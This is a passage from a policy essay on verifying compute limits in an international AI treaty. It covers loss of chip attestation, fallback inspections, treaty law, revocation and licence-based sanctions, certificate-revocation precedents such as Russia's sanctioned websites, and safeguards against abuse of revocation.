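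The next step requires the state to give up some secrecy. It could agree to let compliance tests output more than the usual yes or no. People could also examine its declarations directly, starting with the state's own employees and ending, if necessary, with foreign inspectors reading its code. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of the clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest punishing ambiguous violations with a partial penalty, or with a penalty applied with some probability, so that a state cannot build one large violation out of several ambiguous ones.

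This ladder needs two changes when none of a state's chips can be attested. Loss of attestation alone should never lead to a partial penalty, because a manufacturer's flaw is not evidence against the state that bought the chips. The shutdown must also come much earlier, because a million chips can complete the run in the table above in only seven hours. A brief shutdown implies no accusation if the treaty imposes it automatically on every state in this position.

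Shutting down a million chips would cost $48 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. A reasonable sequence would be to switch off everything except essential services on the first day, confirm this from the electricity supplier's records, and reconnect the chips in small groups as inspectors check the links. The state could resume ordinary use within weeks, but not large training runs.

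If an honest state loses attestation once every ten years on average, and the losses are independent, it has only a 1.4% chance of losing it three or more times in five years. Three losses in that period would therefore justify investigating both the state and its suppliers, since bad chips could produce the same pattern.

### One chip model or several

Two states with equally large fleets can have very different chances of losing attestation on every chip. Suppose each has 500,000 chips, and each chip model has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that stops all chips of that model from being attested during the treaty. A state that relies on one model has a 10% chance of losing attestation on its whole fleet, compared with 0.01% for a state that has four models in equal numbers. The second state does have a 34% chance of losing attestation on at least a quarter of its fleet. Both states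 lose attestation on 50,000 chips on average, but the second can nearly always move its important work to chips that can still be attested.

If a state's only chip model comes from a rival's company, the state also depends on that rival for the repair. The treaty could require chip makers to release repairs to all parties on the same day. It could also give states with only one model priority for outside sensors and encourage them to buy a second model, though export controls may prevent the purchase.

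To treat states equally, the treaty should set the same limit on the number of unattested chips each can run. A rule based on the share of a state's chips that can't be attested would restrict a small state with all 5,000 of its chips unattested but not a large state with 100,000 unattested out of a million, although the large state could do far more with them. The treaty could let each state run 1,000 unattested chips without restriction, since these would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

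A state whose chips can no longer be attested will complain that its rival can now pull ahead. It might ask the rival to stop large training runs until the chips can be attested again. The treaty should not require this pause, even though it sounds fair, because any state could then halt its rival's progress by compromising its own keys. A state that was falling behind would have a strong incentive to do so.

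### Grace periods and costs

A state that has lost attestation needs time to replace or re-enrol its chips, but monitoring can continue while it does so. The treaty can limit how the chips are used from the first day and still give the state a generous deadline for repairs. The state would not be found in breach during that time as long as it follows the fallback rules. It might have 24 hours to declare its chips and current jobs, and a week to admit inspectors.

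An extension, like a delay in revocation, should depend on access for inspectors. The UK government (2026) complained in September that the IAEA's Board had given Iran extra time for more than a year without getting better cooperation. Iran would answer that it was under threat of attack for much of that time. A state might likewise fear that inspectors' records would help an enemy target its data centres, and could reasonably ask for safeguards on how inspectors store the locations.

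The treaty also needs money for fallback monitoring before attestation fails. IAEA (2025) put the cost of the extra monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions. At the end of August 2025, pledges covered the work only until January 2026. A verifier that has to appeal for donations each year could be unable to fund its fallback when it is needed.

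A levy on chips would provide steadier funding, and a rate of 0.5% would raise $150 million from a million $30,000 chips. The fund would pay for inspectors and sensors immediately, and the treaty body could later recover the money from the maker if its design was negligent, or from the state if it broke its own keys. Making the state that holds the chips pay in every case would reward a rival that published an attack. But fully compensating that state for idle chips might make a failure profitable if its chips were old.

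### What does the Vienna Convention allow?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets default rules for when a state may suspend or leave a treaty. China is a party, and the United States is not a party but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The International Court of Justice has said that the rules discussed here reflect customary law in many respects.

Article 60 covers material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty materially breaches it, the other may suspend or terminate it. In a treaty with many parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, and lawyers commonly give disarmament as the example. An AI cap would probably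 qualify, since one state's secret training run could alter the balance for all.

Whether a state is in breach when none of its chips can be attested depends on how the treaty words its duty. If the state must deliver valid attestations, a flaw introduced by the chip maker could put it in violation of an essential provision. A better wording would require the state to protect its keys, report failures and accept fallback checks, so that it could lose every attestation and still comply. Under that wording, deliberately compromising its own keys would itself be a breach, as would refusing to admit inspectors.

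Under Article 61, a state may plead impossibility if an object indispensable for performing the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may suspend the treaty but not terminate it. A state whose chips cannot be attested could argue that its keys were such an object. This would excuse it at most from its duty to attest, because a state with broken keys can still refrain from a forbidden training run. A state also cannot plead impossibility that results from its own breach, so the argument is unavailable to a state that broke its keys in violation of the treaty. Iran made a similar claim when it said that safeguards had become "materially impracticable", and the IAEA answered that Iran could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances.

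Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. The parties to a treaty with rules on key revocation clearly foresaw that keys might fail, so this plea would be weak both for the holder state and for a rival that wanted to leave because it could no longer verify compliance.

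The International Court of Justice interpreted both articles narrowly in 1997, when Hungary tried to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams on the Danube. The Court rejected Hungary's arguments of impossibility and changed circumstances, partly because the treaty provided ways to adjust the project. An AI treaty with workable fallback rules would be similarly hard to escape.

None of this helps in the first days, because a state that invokes these articles must notify the other parties and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. Many arms control treaties also let a party withdraw when extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. A rival that sees a million unverifiable chips will not want to wait that long. Without agreed fallback rules, its only lawful choices would be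 to stay in the treaty without being able to verify compliance or to begin withdrawing.

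## Could revocation be used as a sanction?

A state whose chips can't be attested has to accept limits on how it uses them, even if it has broken no rule. A rival might therefore want to cause a loss of attestation, to punish a violation or to gain an advantage. How much harm it could do depends on what else relies on the keys.

Revocation by itself ends trust in a chip's statements but doesn't stop the chip, so its owner can still train a model on it.

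This makes revocation alone a poor punishment. In the game described earlier, losing attestation hurt an honest state far less than being caught in a secret training run. Revocation also hurts the verifier, which can no longer check what the chips are doing. Without good fallback checks, revoking sound keys as a punishment could even give an honest state a reason to cheat.

### When a missing attestation stops the chip

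Revocation becomes far more powerful if a chip needs permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes an "operating licence" for AI chips, renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator. A security module in the chip would stop it from operating once the licence lapsed. CNAS intends this for chips acquired in violation of export controls, or whose users refuse a legally required check.

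Baker and colleagues describe a version that depends on attestation:

1. The chip signs a record of its workload.
2. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the record.
3. If everything is in order, the verifier signs a confirmation, which lets the chip run at full speed for another period.
4. A chip that receives no confirmation throttles itself.

If the authority revokes a chip's certificate, the check in step 2 fails and the chip slows down when its current licence runs out, without anyone sending it a command. With 30-day licences that expire on evenly spread dates, a fleet of a million chips would lose about 33,000 chips a day and half its capacity in 15 days. With one-day licences, the whole fleet would stop within a day. Short licences therefore let the authority act quickly against a cheating state, but they also give a wrongly accused state almost no time to object.

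Baker and colleagues also suggest a milder design, in which a few of the holder state's own chips approve the licence requests and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier learns of every licence but cannot refuse one, so a revocation would leave the fleet running. The holder state would need to keep spare approving chips in secure places, since a saboteur who destroyed all the approving chips would cut off its licences.

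Attestation can also affect trade, and this requires no special hardware. A chip maker could refuse to sell new chips to a state whose existing ones fail attestation, and cloud customers with confidential data could take their business elsewhere. This works slowly, because a state that normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year would fall behind but could run the old ones for years.

### Three ways to abuse the system

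During a trade dispute, for example, a government could order a chip maker under its jurisdiction to revoke a rival's certificates and give "key compromise" as the reason. The rival would find this hard to disprove, because an isolation test that finds no copied key doesn't show that the key is secret. Whoever requests a revocation therefore has to bear the burden of proof.

Refusing to re-enrol chips is less conspicuous. Suppose a real flaw has forced the authority to revoke a million chips. At the fastest pace assumed earlier, fifty teams of inspectors would need about seven months to re-enrol them, but ten would need nearly three years. An authority that sent ten could blame its budget or a shortage of trained staff, and the holder state would struggle to prove bad faith.

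A state could also buy one chip of the model its rival uses, extract the key and publish it anonymously. If every chip has its own key, the authority needs to revoke only that one, but other states may doubt the whole design. Nobody can tell from the published key whether the extraction took a $1,000 kit or a national laboratory, or whether somebody leaked the key from the factory. Before revoking a fleet, the authority should therefore ask for the extraction to be repeated on a chip it chooses, and record the cost. If the attack is cheap, the authority has to act whatever the publisher's motive, because the flaw is real.

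A state that relies on the same chip model has a reason not to publish an attack, since its own chips would lose their attestation too. That reason disappears if each side uses only chips from its own companies.

### Russian websites lose their certificates

Internet certificate authorities have already revoked certificates for political reasons. In *Where .ru?*, Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues (2022) tracked the certificates of websites under Russia's national domains after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. For domains on the US and UK sanctions lists, the American authority DigiCert revoked all 308 of its certificates, and Sectigo revoked all 164. Let's Encrypt, a free American service, revoked 196 of about 16,000. Six of the ten largest authorities for Russian sites stopped issuing certificates to them.

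Jonker and colleagues found that virtually all the sites that lost a certificate or hosting provider soon had a new one. Certificate authorities went on issuing about 115,000 certificates a day for Russian domains, down from 130,000 before the war, and Let's Encrypt's share rose from 92% to 99%.

Russia's digital ministry set up its own certificate authority in March 2022, apparently after DigiCert revoked the certificate of the bank VTB. Major browsers don't trust this authority, so users had to add its root certificate themselves or switch to a state-approved browser. Internet scans up to mid-May found only 170 of its certificates in use, 36 of them on sanctioned domains. In a conference presentation, Ramesh gives a higher figure, 3,722 domains signed by May. Both figures are tiny compared with the more than 800,000 certificates that other authorities issued for Russian domains in the same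 period.

The Russian registrar RU-CENTER advised customers in sanctioned industries to buy from GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned certificate authority, and this worked for four years. On 13 June 2026, GlobalSign began revoking Russian companies' certificates. РИА Новости's *GlobalSign начал отзыв цифровых SSL-сертификатов у российских компаний* (2026) quotes a letter from the head of its Russian unit, who said the revocations were purely a compliance matter, unrelated to any security flaw, and blamed new industry rules. OpenNET's *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) disputes that new rules were the cause, because the rule against certifying companies on sanctions lists dates from 2022 or earlier. It suggests that GlobalSign's lawyers or regulators had changed their reading of EU sanctions law.

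The ministry expected short outages at worst and pointed companies to its free national certificates, according to Rambler's *GlobalSign начал принудительный отзыв SSL-сертификатов у компаний из России*. Two days after the revocations began, IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) found the national certificates on only 17 of about 165,000 Russian sites, compared with 13.4% for GlobalSign and about 74% for Let's Encrypt.

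Russian sites could get around the revocations because browsers accept certificates from many authorities. Under a treaty with a single authority, a state that was cut off could not turn to another, and a new national root would help only if the other parties agreed to accept it. On the web, many countries would be exposed if authorities extended such revocations, since *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that US-based authorities issue most of the certificates in both the EU and the BRICS group, which includes Russia and China.

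Withdrawing foreign certificates may also strengthen the government it is meant to weaken. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* argues this about Russia. Losing foreign certificates gives citizens a reason to install their government's root certificate, which lets the government impersonate any website to them.

### ICANN refuses to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, to revoke Russia's national domains, arrange for certificates issued within them to be revoked and shut down some of the internet's root servers in Russia. ICANN's head, Göran Marby, declined two days later. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes him as writing that "we have no sanction-levying authority". He added that agreed policies did not let ICANN disconnect a country's domains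 on its own initiative. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the registry for internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw addresses from Russian networks. internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) notes that RIPE NCC's board reiterated its neutrality.

Russia kept its domains, but in March it ordered state-owned websites to use only Russian hosting, network and domain-name providers. Most other sites stayed with their existing providers. By late May, 73.9% of Russian domains had their name servers entirely in Russia, up from 67.0% in 2017.

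ICANN could easily refuse that part of the request because it had no power over certificates. A treaty secretariat that could suspend a state's chips would face much more pressure to do so, and it would need an equally clear rule to cite when refusing.

### Certificates for internet routes

Network operators tell each other which internet addresses they can reach, and one operator can falsely claim another's addresses. To prevent this, five regional registries run a certificate system that lets the holder of an address block state which network may announce it. In 2013, researchers at Boston University showed that an authority could misuse this system to remove the authorisation for one chosen block, even several levels below it in the hierarchy, and reissue the neighbouring certificates so that no one else was affected. Some authorities could do this to networks in countries outside their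 jurisdiction.

When an internet route's authorisation disappears, the route's status usually becomes "not found" and most networks keep using it, much as a chip keeps running after losing its attestation. If another authorisation covers the same addresses but names a different network, the status becomes "invalid" and many networks discard the route. For both routes and chips, the damage depends on how others respond to missing proof.

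The 2013 research showed what authorities could do, but it involved no real target that had to respond. The closest real case was in 2011, when Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to freeze the registration of four blocks of IP addresses as part of a criminal investigation. RIPE NCC complied, but later concluded that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, lifted the freeze and took the Dutch state to court.

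In 2014 members of the Boston group proposed that the holder of a routing certificate sign its consent to a revocation, and that monitors raise an alarm if the consent is missing. A treaty could adopt the same procedure. A missing signature should not block a revocation, since a state that stole its own key would never sign, but the other parties would know which cases to examine.

### NVIDIA, Washington and Beijing

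In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator asked about tracking and remote shutdown, and demanded documents on an alleged backdoor (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). US lawmakers had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require technology that tracks exported chips, to curb smuggling. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reported that the Act left room for remote kill switches later. The White House was also considering chip tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

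NVIDIA rejected both the accusation and the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, where researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. NVIDIA does accept optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

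The objection about a single point of failure applies to any licensing scheme, because anyone who disabled the licensing service could stop every chip that depended on it. The comparison with the Clipper chip fits a treaty less well, since both sides would have agreed to the mechanism and could inspect it. But a compulsory licence would still be a control that the user cannot turn off, which is what NVIDIA objects to.

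On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their GPUs to US export inspectors, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Business Today). It only reads data from the machines, and it includes cryptographic attestation on the two newest GPU generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). NVIDIA has not announced penalties for non-compliance (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

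Fleet Intelligence doesn't switch chips off, but NVIDIA can deny future chips to a company that refuses to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Beijing could see this as confirmation that optional tools become compulsory, with an American company and American inspectors in charge. Washington would answer that smugglers have reportedly moved billions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware to China.

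Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They see value in chips that refuse forbidden work, but they urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, so they call for approval by several parties. CNAS is more favourable to licences and hopes they would allow export controls aimed at particular users instead of broad bans.

### Does the threat keep states in or drive them out?

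A treaty needs a penalty that a powerful state would feel, and stopping that state's chips has several advantages. It interrupts a forbidden training run, whereas a fine comes afterwards. The penalty can also start small and increase. The prospect of it might even increase trade, because a government may allow more chip exports if it knows the chips can be stopped.

But buyers would plan for it. CNAS warns that far-reaching export controls could lead to the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, and an off switch in a rival's hands would provide much the same motive. Suppose a chip lasts five years, and at the start of each year there is a probability h that a rival stops it for good. The expected years of use are

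(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + (1 − h)⁴ + (1 − h)⁵.

A domestic chip that performs 60% as well as the foreign chip, costs the same and cannot be stopped from abroad provides the equivalent of three years of use. The foreign chip provides 3.7 years if h is 10% but only 2.7 if h is 20%, so the buyer should switch once h exceeds about 17%. A cautious government would switch earlier, because a rival is most likely to stop the chips in a crisis, when they are most valuable.

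Russia's experience only partly supports the fear of a split. Four years after the first revocations, hardly any Russian sites used the national root, because free foreign certificates were still available and browsers didn't accept the domestic ones. China may be more willing to accept the disadvantages of leaving. When President Trump allowed exports of the H200 GPU in December 2025, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, given the suspicion of backdoors (TRT World), which had arisen even though no one had switched off a chip.

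The threat of revocation probably does more good than harm if it applies to every party's chips and no rival can carry it out alone. If only one side controlled the licence, the main effect would be to push the other side to build its own chips.

### What the law of countermeasures would allow

If one state breaks a duty it owes to another, the injured state may temporarily withhold a duty of its own to make the first state comply. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001, and international courts treat many of them as customary law. The injured state must first demand compliance and, except in urgent cases, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it must end when the other state complies. It may not infringe fundamental human rights.

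A finding of "not verifiable" would not justify a countermeasure, because it does not establish a breach. A state that took a countermeasure because it wrongly believed its rival had cheated would itself break the law.

Permanent revocation would have difficulty meeting the reversibility test, but a suspension or a withheld licence could meet it. Computing time lost during a suspension cannot be recovered, but the law requires only that the state imposing the measure choose, as far as possible, one that lets normal relations resume.

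Revocation would have to be proportionate to the breach. In the 1997 Danube judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia, but also that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting 80–90% of the river's shared water. If a state hid a training run on 5,000 chips, stopping 5,000 chips would cost it $240,000 a day at the rental price used earlier, and stopping a million would cost 200 times as much. Stopping a million might be defensible for a few days, while inspectors look for the forbidden model, but hardly for months. Hospitals and other essential services would need an exemption from the start.

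A countermeasure may target only the state responsible. Revoking every chip of one model to punish one buyer would breach the duties owed to all the other states that use that model.

These conditions do not apply when a state refuses to sell chips that no agreement obliges it to sell, because the refusal may be unfriendly but breaks no duty and so needs no legal excuse. The conditions also do not directly bind companies. GlobalSign was following sanctions law, and a chip maker could also revoke a rival state's certificates at the request of its own government. If the government directed the revocation, it would count as the government's own act, but the rival state would have to prove that the government directed it. The treaty should therefore make each state responsible for revocations by companies in its territory. It can also set its own penalties and procedures, which would then replace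 the general rules.

### Which safeguards would work?

Four safeguards recur in this debate, and none of them stops every form of abuse:

| Safeguard | Revocation without cause | Refusal to re-enrol | Key published to discredit a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grounds only | Forbids it | No effect | No effect if the flaw is real |
| Public log | Exposes it | Exposes it if requests are logged | Allows comparison with similar cases |
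| Separate sanctions procedure | Removes one motive | Removes one motive | Little effect |
| Duty to restore | Limits how long it lasts | Forbids it | Limits the damage |

A rule that allows revocation only on technical grounds would have prohibited what GlobalSign did, since its representative said no security flaw was involved. But a dishonest authority would claim to have found one. The rule therefore works only if the authority must produce evidence that others can check, such as a signature from an isolation test.

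A public log would record every suspension and revocation with its date, its reason and the parties that signed it, and verifiers would ignore any revocation missing from it. The log could use random labels instead of serial numbers to avoid revealing where a state keeps its chips. It should also include each request for re-enrolment, so that everyone could see if the authority re-enrolled one state's chips in two months and left another's waiting for a year. However, a log cannot force anyone to act, and recording DigiCert's 2022 revocations publicly did not make them less effective.

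A separate sanctions procedure would protect the revocation list from politics. The list would contain only facts about keys, and a political body would impose penalties by withholding licences, with approval from several parties. This would be fairer, and it would also let the verifier check that the sanction is working, because a chip with a sound key and no licence can go on attesting that it is idle. If the authority revoked the key instead, the verifier would need inspectors or electricity meters to check that the chip was idle.

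The duty to restore needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days after a repair has passed inspection, and the countdown should pause while the holder state keeps inspectors out. If the authority missed the deadline through its own fault, the chips would receive temporary certificates. For licensed chips, a neutral state could also hold reserve licences and release them if the authority unlawfully stopped renewals.

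A large reserve would undermine the penalty, though. A cheating state that obtained 90 days of reserve licences for a million chips could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations, 300 times as many as a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The reserve licences could instead work only for chips under the slow-link restriction described earlier, which would keep essential services running.
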